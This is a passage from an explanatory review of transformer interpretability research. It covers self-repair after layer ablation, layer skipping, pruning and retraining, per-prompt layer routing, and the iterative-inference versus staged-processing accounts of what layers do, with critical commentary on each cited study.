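Anti-erasure changes how we should interpret the "Paris" example. If later layers subtract 1.2 in response to layer 20 whenever the model is intact, the layer's net contribution is only 0.8. Removing the layer measures this correctly, and the direct effect of 2.0 overstates it. If later layers instead add 1.2 only after the removal, the intact model gets 2.0 from layer 20, and the removal understates the layer's role. In both cases, the direct effect is 2.0 and the total effect is 0.8.

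Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured two ways a model compensates for ablated attention heads on one task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". Some heads retrieve the name and raise its logit, while later heads suppress it. When the researchers ablated ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits of Mary's lead over John. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, larger contributions from other components for 0.51, and normalization for most of the rest.

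They then compared six Pythia models after ablations that removed a direct contribution of 0.5 logits from each. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits, so the correct name's lead grew slightly. The largest, with 12 billion parameters, restored only about 0.12.

Logit lens readings of the intact models suggest a reason. In the four smaller models, the correct name's lead rises above its final value in earlier layers and then falls. In the two largest, the lead is highest at the output. Smaller models may therefore use more late suppression to lower an excessive lead, which leaves more suppression that can be reduced after damage. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this explanation is correlational. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that self-repair is as strong in large models as in small ones.

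Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that apparent self-repair is always opposition that was already present. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal for the answer. Instead of deleting these neurons, they varied their signal by degrees, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through no signal (λ = 0) to the signal for the opposite answer (λ = −1). At each strength, they measured how much a later unit, such as a neuron, contributed to the correct answer, and fitted the line

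contribution = b + γλ,

where b and γ are constants for that unit.

For example, a unit with b = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is gone. Its response follows the same line throughout, so no backup has switched on, but comparing only these two points would make it appear that the unit had switched from opposing the answer to supporting it.

Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the units' contributions fairly well at two strengths in between. A backup that switched on at a threshold would produce a bend instead of a line, so this fit is good evidence against such backups among these units.

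It is weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The response also stopped being linear at strengths beyond −1, and removing a whole layer may disturb the model much more than changing one or two neurons.

However, whole layers do oppose each other in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, the two outputs had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If they have equal magnitude, the second layer cancels about a fifth of the first layer's output. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and absent from GPT-2 and the Phi models.

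To test whether the second layer was responding to the first, Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of the first layer's output the second received. Doubling that output made the second layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it weakened the opposition, and in some early layers the second layer's output began to point in the same direction as the removed output, as if partly replacing it. These measurements compare whole vectors, so they don't show how much of the answer's logit the second layer restores.

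### Which layers the later ones depend on

A layer can also change what later layers compute without changing the answer's logit. Csordás and colleagues therefore measured the change in each later layer's whole output when they skipped an earlier layer. Most of their tests used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on problems from GSM8K. They proceeded as follows:

1. Run the intact model and save the vector c(l) that each layer l adds to the residual stream.
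2. Run the same prompt again, skipping one layer s, and save the new vectors c′(l).
3. For every layer l after s, compute the relative change ‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖.
4. Take the largest value over all token positions and prompts, then repeat with another s.

If a later layer's output changes from (3, 4) to (3, 1), for instance, the difference has length 3 and the original has length 5, so the relative change is 0.6.

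Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' outputs a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the model's predictions about as much. Csordás and colleagues infer that the second-half layers are important for the prediction but mostly don't build on one another.

This experiment measures two possible effects of a layer together. The layer may help predict the next token at its own position, or it may compute something that attention later carries to other positions, such as an intermediate result in a calculation. To isolate the second effect, the researchers picked a position in the text and skipped the layer only up to that point. They measured the change only at the positions after it, where the layer still ran normally. Any effect on those future tokens must have passed through the attention sublayers of later layers.

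Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on future tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The effect inevitably shrinks somewhat with depth, because fewer attention sublayers remain to carry information to future tokens. But a layer just past the middle still has more than 30 layers above it, so this alone doesn't explain the large drop near the middle.

Three other measurements changed at about the same depth:

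- The length of a layer's output relative to the residual stream fell sharply, then rose again in the last few layers.
- The cosine similarity between a layer's output and the residual stream changed from mostly negative to positive. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as a change from erasing existing features to strengthening them.
- Logit lens readings began to converge on the final prediction, with a falling KL divergence and more overlap between the top five tokens.

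Together, these findings fit a model that gathers and combines information in its first half and adjusts the current prediction in its second. But they are not independent evidence. When a layer's output is small relative to the residual stream, it barely changes the stream's direction, so later layers receive almost the same normalized input and we should expect them to respond less. This can't explain the whole pattern, because the same small outputs still had a large effect on the current prediction.

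The main results also come from only 10 prompts. Csordás and colleagues took maxima across tokens because a deep layer might matter only for a rare token that needs a long computation. A large maximum may therefore come from a single unusual token. The small maxima are more convincing, because they mean that even the most affected token in the sample hardly changed, but 10 prompts could easily miss a rare use of a late layer.

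The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, and less strongly in Qwen3 8B and 14B. Qwen3 32B was an exception because its early layers worked mostly independently and it combined information from earlier positions only around layer 40, though its late layers also had little effect on future tokens. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the skipping test on seven families of protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids instead of text. In most of them, late layers again had little influence on later computation. In ESM3, skipping the earliest layers had the weakest effects.

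These results seem to conflict with the Hydra effect. The skipping results suggest that later layers hardly respond when a layer in the second half of the model is removed, but McGrath and colleagues found strong compensation for ablations at layer 23 of 32. The models and prompts differ, but the two measures could also disagree within one model, because a small relative change doesn't rule out self-repair. Suppose a later layer's output has length 10 and changes by a vector of length 1. The relative change is only 0.1, but if that vector points in the direction that raises the answer's logit, it can make up for much of the loss.

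### Three reasons for a small removal effect

If removing a layer barely changes the output, the layer may do little on that task, another layer may duplicate its work, or later layers may repair the loss. An invented example shows how to tell these three cases apart. A late layer Z adds 2 to the answer's logit if a certain number in the hidden state is at least 1. The number starts at 0, and two earlier layers, A and then B, can write to it. In the first case, only B writes a 1. In the second, both do. In the third, A writes a 1, and B writes one only if the number is still 0. The table gives the loss in the answer's logit.

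| Experiment | A does nothing | A and B duplicate each other | B repairs the loss of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove A and hold B's output at its intact value | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Removing A alone gives the same result in all three cases. Removing A and B together does more damage than the sum of the separate losses if B either duplicates A's work or repairs its loss, so this test can't distinguish duplication from repair. Distinguishing them requires removing A and inserting the output that B produced in the intact run. This exposes the full loss if B is a repairing layer, because B can no longer change its output to compensate, but it has no effect if B is a duplicate, because B was already doing the work.

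The last experiment also shows a loss if B normally opposes A and stops doing so when A is removed. B's contribution in the intact model can help distinguish this case from backup. If B lowers the answer's logit in the intact model and still lowers it, but by less, after A is removed, then B is opposing the answer less rather than replacing A.

A researcher can remove a layer, see which later layers change most, and hold those layers' outputs at their values from before the removal while the rest of the model runs. Holding every later layer and the final normalization fixed would only measure the removed layer's direct effect again. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues ran this kind of test on attention heads. In every Pythia model, the backup heads they selected responded in ways that protected the answer. As a control, they held heads that had barely responded.

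As a further control, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests whether later layers in a vision model respond to the loss of a block's specific computation or to any disturbance. It compares ablating the block with unrelated disturbances of the same size. The compensation depended on what the block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

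## How a layer's importance varies with the task, the test and the input

Hinostroza and colleagues showed that removing one layer can severely impair a model's mathematical ability while barely affecting its coding. The damage also depends on how a test scores the model's output, so a layer can be essential on one test and dispensable on another that uses the same questions.

### The same questions scored in three ways

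Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested the damaged models on MMLU. They scored the answers in three ways:

- Option likelihood compares the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options and counts the most probable one as its answer.
- Continuation likelihood uses the probability of the answer's tokens as a continuation of the prompt.
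- Free generation lets the model write until it reaches a final answer.

Removing the earliest layers caused most of the damage on both likelihood measures. When the model generated answers freely, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. Someone using only a likelihood measure would conclude that most layers are dispensable on MMLU.

Likelihood scoring can hide the damage from removing a layer. In an invented example, the right answer to a multiple-choice question is B, and the intact model gives "B" a probability of 0.80. Without a certain layer, the model gives "B" only 0.06, the other three letters 0.02 each, and the word "The" 0.50. Option-likelihood scoring compares only the four letters, so the damaged model still gets the question right. In free generation, it starts with "The", and its score depends on whether it can write a sensible answer from there.

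Longer outputs also give errors more chances to occur. If removing a layer causes a fatal mistake at one token in a hundred, a 200-token answer has only a 13 percent chance of avoiding one (0.99²⁰⁰). On a test that scores only one token per question, the chance is 99 percent.

Song and colleagues conclude that middle and deep layers support reasoning and long-range coherence. They may be right, but removing a layer that only helps the model put its answer in the format the grader expects would produce the same drop. Gromov and colleagues' test with written reasoning showed that free generation doesn't always expose damage. They chose a block of layers that looked redundant, whereas Song and colleagues tested layers throughout the model.

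### Where retrieval and reasoning appear to happen

Song and colleagues also compared tasks. The table gives their results for removing single layers from Llama 3.1 8B. In key–value retrieval, the model must find the value that belongs to a given key. MathQA is a multiple-choice mathematics test.

| Task | Scoring | Layers whose removal hurt most | Largest drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Likelihood | Early | 0.3 |
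| Key–value retrieval | Likelihood | First few | 0.8 |
| MathQA | Likelihood | Early, with some loss in the middle | 0.06 |
| GSM8K with written reasoning | Generation | Early and middle | 0.6 or more |

One study concludes that knowledge and retrieval depend mainly on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. The comparison has a serious flaw, because the study scored the knowledge and retrieval tasks by likelihood but GSM8K by generation. Its own MMLU experiment shows that this difference alone can make deeper layers look important. A retrieval test with free generation would help separate the effect of the task from the effect of the scoring method.

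The layers that matter most for reasoning also differ between models. In Qwen3 8B, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 lowered GSM8K accuracy substantially, by more than 0.5 in the worst cases. Layer 35 is the model's last layer, so removing it may damage written output in general. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing early and middle layers caused the greatest losses, which doesn't fit the claim that reasoning relies mainly on deep layers.

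Retrieval can also depend on layers after the first few. In the older LLaMA 7B, accuracy on key–value retrieval fell when Song and colleagues removed layer 8 or 10. When they removed single attention heads from layer 8, accuracy fell by at most about 0.05. A loss that small is weak evidence for their claim that retrieval is concentrated in a few heads.

Additional information in the prompt can make a layer less important. On OpenBookQA, a science test, Llama 3.1 8B lost less accuracy from layer removal when each question came with supporting evidence. The difference was greatest for middle and deep layers, perhaps because the model no longer had to recall the relevant fact.

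Training can also affect how much a layer matters. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did better on GSM8K and was slightly more robust to the removal of deep layers, but it remained vulnerable to the removal of early and middle layers.

### Retraining after losing a quarter of the layers

A single removal without retraining is a harsh test because the remaining layers cannot adapt. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed about 25 percent of the layers from four models, then retrained each pruned model on the intact model's answers to tens of thousands of prompts. They used QLoRA, which stores the model's weights in 4 bits and trains only small matrices added to them, so the retraining fits on one GPU.

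The table shows how much of the intact model's score each pruned model kept when the researchers chose which layers to remove by cosine score, using prompts from the Dolci dataset. The classification column averages seven multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ require the model to write working code, and XSUM requires it to summarize news articles.

| Model | Classification | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM |
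|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 76% | 63% | 39% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 26% | 39% | 30% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81% | 33% | 28% | 40% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 40% | 51% | 72% | 7% |

The Llama model kept an average of 63.4 percent of its score on the four generative tests, compared with 90.3 percent on classification. Shrestha and colleagues describe summarization as relatively robust. This is true of three of the models, but Mistral lost almost all of its ability to summarize.

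These percentages make the classification results look better than they are, because guessing alone gets many multiple-choice questions right. On HellaSwag, which has four options, Llama's accuracy fell from about 0.59 to 0.49, so it kept 83 percent of its original score. But its margin over guessing fell from 0.34 to 0.24, so it kept only 70 percent of that margin. Using the margin over guessing for all seven tests lowers Llama's average from 90 to about 76 percent, the same as on GSM8K. Much of that drop comes from OpenBookQA, where even the intact model scored only 9 points above guessing. Without OpenBookQA, this average is 86 percent.

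For Llama, the gap between classification and generation is clear on code but much less clear on mathematics. The other three models kept so little of their GSM8K scores that guessing probably can't explain their gap.

Shrestha and colleagues also retrained three pruned models for the test itself, updating all their weights on the intact models' solutions to GSM8K training problems, eight per problem. Llama's accuracy on new problems rose from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent for the intact model. Qwen's rose from 2.1 to 65.2 percent, compared with 89.4 percent when intact, and Mistral's reached only 11.3 percent, compared with 46.1 percent when intact.

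They call this a favourable setting and take the remaining gap as evidence that the loss is hard to repair. However, the pruned Llama had reached 60.1 percent on GSM8K with the general Dolci prompts and the lighter QLoRA training, so 51.5 percent isn't the limit of what it can recover. Mistral had also scored higher with that setup, at about 18 percent. Training on such narrow data may have hurt the results.

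Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised Mistral's accuracy further, to 28.5 percent, but it fell sharply with more training. All these results are still well below those of the intact models, but they took modest computation.

Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, which had far more retraining, provides some evidence about larger retraining budgets. NVIDIA made it by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and retraining it on about 94 billion tokens. After additional training on Dolci prompts, it scored 23.9 percent on GSM8K. Shrestha and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive because the model lost twice as large a share of its layers. NVIDIA reports better results after further training stages that include mathematics and code.

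Pruning fewer layers preserves more performance but gives a smaller speedup. Removing two layers kept about 85 to 90 percent of the original performance and made two of the models 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast. Removing a quarter of the layers made them about 1.3 times as fast.

### Lost skills and degenerate text

A pruned model may fail a reasoning test because it has started to repeat itself, not because it has lost a skill the problem requires. To separate these causes, Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B and measured how often the output repeated four-token sequences.

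Repetition explained some of the failures caused by removing a layer. Removing layer 2 from Qwen made its text more repetitive and sharply lowered its accuracy. But near other sharp accuracy drops in Qwen and Llama, the text remained largely intact. Removing layer 24 from Mistral made the model ramble after giving a valid answer, but didn't lower its accuracy.

Repetition can't explain the arithmetic errors that one pruned model made in a fluent solution to a problem about 32 chickens that each lay 6 eggs a day. The model chose the right operations but calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, then 364 × 7 as 2,448 instead of 2,548.

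The researchers therefore designed a test in which the model produces only one token:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "Question: What is (7 + 5) - 6? Answer:".
2. Compare its probabilities for the digits 0 to 9 without letting it write anything.
3. Count the answer as correct if the right digit is the most probable, and also record how much its log-probability has changed from the intact model.
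4. Repeat with 200 problems.

Removing layers near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both measures. The same region was important for GSM8K, so lost arithmetic ability probably explains some of the failures on that test. Removing a quarter of the layers from three models reduced their average accuracy on the one-token test to 29 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Retraining recovered only part of the loss. Llama's accuracy was 60 percent before pruning and 50 percent after retraining.

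This is good evidence that the damage goes beyond bad writing, because the model only has to produce one token. It is less direct evidence about arithmetic in word problems, because the test requires two operations in a single pass through the layers, while a model solving a GSM8K problem can write down the intermediate result 12 before it subtracts 6. Even the intact Llama got about 40 percent of these sums wrong.

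Code allows a similar check, because running a program shows what kind of error it contains. One pruned model wrote `arr[n - 1 - i)`, closing a square bracket with a round one. Removing layer 23 from Qwen caused a sharp rise in such mismatches. Models that had lost a quarter of their layers still often produced unbalanced brackets and undefined variables after retraining.

Most of the programs that the retrained Qwen wrote for HumanEval+ had valid syntax, but far fewer gave the right results. Bracket errors therefore account for only part of the loss.

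### Changes that accuracy misses

Accuracy can also stay the same while other properties of a model change. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention sublayers from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, starting with those that had the lowest cosine scores. On most of their eight datasets, removing eight sublayers lowered accuracy by less than 6 points.

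Even this accuracy result depended on the test. Removing one attention sublayer from Mistral 7B raised its accuracy on SST-2 from 69 to 79 percent but lowered its accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes from 86 to 78 percent. In both tests the model judges whether a film review is positive or negative, but the prompt templates and sets of reviews differ.

Tropeano and colleagues then examined explanations of the models' answers. They used LIME and Kernel SHAP, tools that change parts of a prompt, measure how the prediction changes, and rank the tokens by their apparent influence. An explanation is faithful if the highest-ranked tokens affected the answer. One measure of faithfulness, comprehensiveness, is calculated by deleting the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of tokens and averaging the resulting falls in the model's confidence. A high value means that the selected tokens mattered to the prediction.

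For Llama 3 8B on BoolQ's yes/no questions, removing one attention sublayer left accuracy at 82 percent, but the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations fell from 0.384 to 0.088. Removing three more sublayers raised it to 0.342. The first sublayer was still missing, so its absence alone doesn't explain the low value.

The measure depends on both the model and the explanation tool, and also on the model's confidence. If a pruned model is less confident from the start, deleting important tokens can't lower its confidence as much. Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that this may have caused the falls they observed. Their results are good evidence that an explanation method tested on the intact model needs retesting after pruning, but weaker evidence that the pruned model's reasoning is harder to explain.

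They also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. If a model is 90 percent confident on average in a bin but right only 70 percent of the time, the gap is 0.2.

Removing more attention sublayers generally increased calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, in the Mistral and Llama models, sometimes with little change in accuracy. In the Qwen models, the error shrank on sentiment tests. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that confidence and accuracy both fell, which would narrow the gap without improving the model. Calibration and accuracy therefore need separate tests.

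A change to one layer can also affect how much a model writes. In *DepthKV*, Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026) deleted some of the keys and values that one layer stores from earlier tokens, keeping those for the tokens that had received the most attention. At certain layers, this led Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to write shorter or incomplete summaries of long documents. Summary quality tended to fall most at the layers where the amount of content fell most, with a correlation across layers of 0.52 to 0.99, depending on the model and dataset.

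The correlation arises partly because quality was measured with ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, so a summary that stops early has fewer words to match. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer call the sensitive layers "content amplification layers", but these layers may instead carry information from the document that the model needs in order to continue. The finding is still useful for saving memory, because keeping more tokens at the sensitive layers gave better results than treating all layers equally with the same total storage.

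### Searching for the right layers for one prompt

A layer that most questions in a test need may be unnecessary for some of them, and an average over the test can hide this. Early exit uses such differences by stopping sooner on some inputs, but it can only skip the last layers. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) give each prompt its own path through the layers, which can skip some layers and repeat others without changing any weights. In a four-layer model, for example, one prompt might use layers 1, 2 and 4, and another might use layers 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4.

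They searched for these paths with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries options at random but concentrates on those that have worked well:

1. Start with the normal path, which uses every layer once.
2. Change it by skipping one to four consecutive layers, or by repeating a block of one to four layers up to four times.
3. Run the model on the prompt along the new path. Give a reward of 1 if the answer is correct.
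4. Use the rewards to decide which path to change next, and repeat until the search has made 200 attempts.

To choose the next path, the search usually takes the one with the highest value of

Q/v + c · √(ln V / v) − λ · (length / N),

where Q is the total reward from a path, v is the number of times the search has visited it, V is the total number of attempts, and N is the model's normal number of layers. The first term favours successful paths, the square root favours paths that the search has rarely tried, and the last term penalizes long ones. The constants c and λ set the balance between them.

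With the best path for each question, Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy rose from 10.0 to 84.2 percent on the easiest level of DART-Math, a set of mathematics problems, and from 12.4 to 47.8 percent on the hardest. The search found a path that gave the right answer for over 60 percent of the questions that the tested models had originally answered wrongly.

However, the search uses the correct answer to reward each path, so no one can run it without knowing the answer. The results are therefore an upper bound on what choosing layers for each prompt could achieve. The bound may be very loose, because a path would count as a success even if it led the model to the right letter by chance. On a four-choice test, ten independent guesses include the right answer 94 percent of the time, and the search makes up to 200 attempts.

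The scores on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, suggest that this happened often. All six models reached exactly 95.8 percent, including a base model with 3 billion parameters that started at 27.8 percent, close to chance. Lucky guesses are less likely on DART-Math, where the model has to produce the answer, so the gains there are more informative. A useful control would be to reward the search for reaching a chosen wrong answer. If the search reached wrong answers about as often as correct ones, the correct paths would be weak evidence that the models can solve the problems.

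The search also found shorter paths for over 75 percent of the questions that the models already answered correctly. This was partly to be expected, because a path counts as shorter if it skips even one layer, and Lad and colleagues had found that models keep most of their top predictions when they lose one layer. The shortest 5 percent of successful paths are stronger evidence of redundancy, since they used up to 30 percent fewer layers than the full model.

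The successful paths almost always kept the earliest layers and skipped middle layers most often. On harder problems, they used the layers more evenly. This fits the removal experiments, although the search favoured short paths and chose ones that worked for particular answers.

### Choosing layers without the answer

To use this idea in practice, a system has to choose the path from the prompt alone. The follow-up paper *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) trains a small network to do this, using successful paths that the search found for training problems. The network divides the layers into blocks of up to four and decides whether to skip, keep or repeat each block. It chooses the whole path before the language model runs.

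The table compares the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on DART-Math using the search, which uses the correct answer, and using the trained network, which doesn't. The normal model's score differs between the two experiments, so the gains can be compared more fairly than the totals.

| Difficulty | Normal model, search experiment | With search | Normal model, network experiment | With trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
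| 1 (easiest) | 37.7 | 85.0 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 29.1 | 72.6 | 30.6 | 32.3 |
| 3 | 23.2 | 65.6 | 29.9 | 32.7 |
| 4 | 23.4 | 58.2 | 27.1 | 29.7 |
| 5 (hardest) | 25.8 | 57.5 | 26.1 | 26.9 |

Search gains 32 to 47 points, while the trained network gains 0.8 to 3.5, so most of the apparent benefit disappears when the system can't check the answer. A better network might recover more of that benefit, but much of the search's gain may come from trying many paths until one happens to work.

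The follow-up also reports larger gains when the network proposes five paths and any correct result counts. On the easiest problems, at least one of the five paths gave a correct result 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for five ordinary samples from the normal model. Five different paths thus produce more useful variety than random sampling. But choosing the correct result still requires knowing the answer or having another way to check it.

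The small gains from a single path may still be real. In Qwen1.5-MoE, a network trained only on DART-Math raised accuracy on ASDiv, another set of arithmetic problems, from 59.1 to 63.8 percent. The paper's speed claims are harder to accept. On the easiest DART-Math problems, the model ran an average of 23.3 layers instead of 24, yet the reported time fell by 62 milliseconds, or 17 percent. At the paper's figure of 13 milliseconds per layer, skipping 0.7 layers should save about 9 milliseconds.

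*Dr.LLM* (2025) adds a small router to each layer, which uses the hidden states to decide whether to skip, run or repeat that layer. The routers choose once per prompt, and their choices apply to the whole output. Their training also uses paths found by a search that uses the correct answers, but the trained routers work without those answers. In the follow-up's tests on Llama 3.2 3B, *Dr.LLM* matched the normal model on the easiest problems and did worse at every other difficulty level.

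*MACRO* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) learns a route for each task instead. It reports a 7.2 percent improvement over *Dr.LLM* and a reduction in search time from 14.8 to 1.6 hours per benchmark. The method can also add a saved hidden state back into the residual stream, so the comparison doesn't show that choosing by task is better than choosing by prompt. But it suggests that some of the benefit of changing the layers doesn't require a separate choice for each question.

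## Whether layers refine one prediction or do different work

Li, Li and Zhou's search for better paths could repeat layers as well as skip them. If every layer improves the prediction a little, repeating one should help or at least do no harm. There is less reason to repeat a layer if each has a separate function that it completes in one pass.

In the iterative inference view, all layers improve one prediction. The main competing view is that the layers form stages that do different kinds of work. A third explanation applies only to the late layers, which may contribute little because of how transformers normalize their hidden states, whatever kind of work those layers do.

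### What iterative inference claims

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the source of the layer-swapping experiments described earlier, describes the hypothesis in terms of loss. In this version, each layer makes a small change to a token's hidden state that lowers the loss by gradually shaping the next-token distribution. The paper traces the idea to work by Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) and Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) on residual networks, which are image classifiers whose layers have skip connections.

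To make this exact, let L(h) be the loss of the prediction decoded from hidden state h, which is the negative log-probability of the correct token. If a layer adds the vector f(l) to the hidden state, then

L(h(l) + f(l)) ≈ L(h(l)) + g · f(l),

where g is the gradient of L at h(l). Iterative inference says that g · f(l) is negative for nearly every layer and that f(l) is small enough for the approximation to hold. In the three-token model with "Paris" as the correct answer, the loss starts at 1.55 and falls to 1.06, 0.46 and 0.27, so every layer lowers it.

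L is the loss of the decoded prediction. If it were the loss of the model's final output, g · f(l) would be negative for roughly any layer whose removal makes the model worse, including a layer that only identifies "bank" as a riverside and has no effect on the decoded prediction. The hypothesis would then amount to little more than the claim that layers are useful.

### The evidence for it

The argument for iterative inference usually rests on three findings:

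1. Decoded predictions get closer to the final prediction with depth.
2. Neighbouring layers can change places without much harm.
3. A lens trained for one layer also works on nearby layers.

All three hold fairly well in the models researchers have tested, but each could also hold in a model whose layers do different jobs.

Convergence is partly guaranteed, since the reading after the last layer is the final prediction. Smooth convergence on individual tokens would be better evidence of refinement, but most published curves are averages over many tokens, which can hide sudden jumps. Suppose a ten-layer model makes each prediction in one jump, with the probability of the right token going from 0 to 1 at a single layer. If the jump comes equally often at each layer, the average probability rises steadily by 0.1 per layer, even though the model didn't refine any individual prediction.

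Being able to swap two layers is also weak evidence that they do similar work. Two layers can change places if neither depends on the other's output, whether their jobs are similar or unrelated. For example, one layer could add information about grammar and the next about the topic.

Lad and colleagues have a better test, which compares the layers' outputs. They swap two neighbouring layers, so the later layer receives the hidden state that the earlier one normally receives. They then measure how closely the later layer's output matches that of the layer it replaced, and call this index similarity. In an intact model, neighbouring layers' outputs might differ only because the first layer has already made the correction that the second would otherwise have made. Index similarity can detect this overlap, which a comparison of neighbours in the intact model would miss.

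In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward sublayers before the midpoint behaved as iterative inference predicts. When a sublayer was moved one place earlier, its output was closer to that of the sublayer it replaced than to its own usual output. After the midpoint, moved sublayers mostly kept their usual output, which was nearly at right angles to their neighbours' outputs. Lad and colleagues interpret this as a change from iterative refinement to more specialized work. In the second half of Pythia, the attention sublayers also became unlike their neighbours, but in GPT-2 XL they became more alike, perhaps because that model spreads its work over more layers.

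This result is awkward for iterative inference, because the decoded prediction improves mostly in the second half. Csordás and colleagues describe the second half as refining the prediction. The two descriptions are compatible if "refine" has a different meaning in each. Late layers can each contribute something different and still all raise the right token's logit, in which case they would improve one prediction without repeating the same step.

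The transfer of lenses between layers is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence for iterative inference. The hidden states before and after a layer differ only by what that layer adds, which is often small compared with the running sum. A map that can decode one will therefore usually decode the other, whatever the layer did. Transfer shows that neighbouring layers store their results in a similar format. Iterative inference needs a common format, but so does any model whose later layers use the results of earlier ones.

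### Four stages

Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four stages. They base the division partly on the deletion results, in which the first and last layers mattered most, and partly on CKA, a measure of how similarly two layers arrange a set of inputs. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, neighbouring layers form blocks whose members are more similar to one another, as measured by CKA, than to layers in other blocks.

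| Stage | Rough position | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join tokens into words and names | Attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Work out meanings from context | Accuracy of probes for word sense |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn features into candidate tokens | Neurons that promote tokens |
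| Residual sharpening | Last tenth or so | Remove what no longer helps | Neurons that suppress tokens |

#### Detokenization

A tokenizer may split "refurbishments" into several pieces, which a model has to combine before it can use the word. Lad and colleagues measured how much attention each position pays to the 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens before it. Heads in early layers attended much more to nearby tokens, and this bias weakened with depth. They also compared ordinary sequences of 16 tokens with sequences whose last four tokens form one word. In the sequences ending in one word, but not in the ordinary ones, a head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moved information from the earlier pieces of the word to the last piece, which attended most strongly to the first.

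Csordás and colleagues object that attention to recent tokens may fall either because deeper heads attend further back or because they spread their attention over more tokens. This objection to the attention curves is fair, but studies of how models represent words give stronger support. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that feed-forward sublayers retrieve a representation of the whole word before it appears in the hidden state of the word's last token. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) used causal interventions and found that most of the process happens in the early layers of every architecture it tested.

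*Inside the LLM Word Factory* then tested whether an early hidden state predicts if the model will succeed in joining a split word. It ranked split words by how well the model joined them and kept only the best and worst fifths. The probe was the line from the average hidden state of the failures to that of the successes. A new word's position along this line separated successes from failures, both for words alone and for words in Wikipedia sentences. Leaving out the middle 60 percent makes the task easier, so the probe would probably do worse on typical words. But the interventions don't depend on the probe, and they make this the best-supported of the four stages.

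Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which would explain why removing it is so harmful. They slightly overstate the case when they say this layer depends only on the current token, since its attention sublayer can also use information from earlier tokens.

#### Feature engineering

For the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to tell from a word's hidden states whether it had the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". In five models from five families, the probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell.

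Accuracy peaked at only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Lad and colleagues cite studies in which the accuracy of probes for other properties, such as sentiment and truth, follows a similar curve, which gives the stage some further support.

The other evidence is that the prediction makes little progress at this depth. When Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens, the entropy of the decoded distribution stayed high through the early and middle layers. They also write that its KL divergence from the final output was low there, but this must be a slip for "high". A low divergence would mean that the middle layers already predict almost what the model will output, and it would conflict with their plots, where the divergence falls steadily from around the middle on a scale that goes up to 8 or 10.

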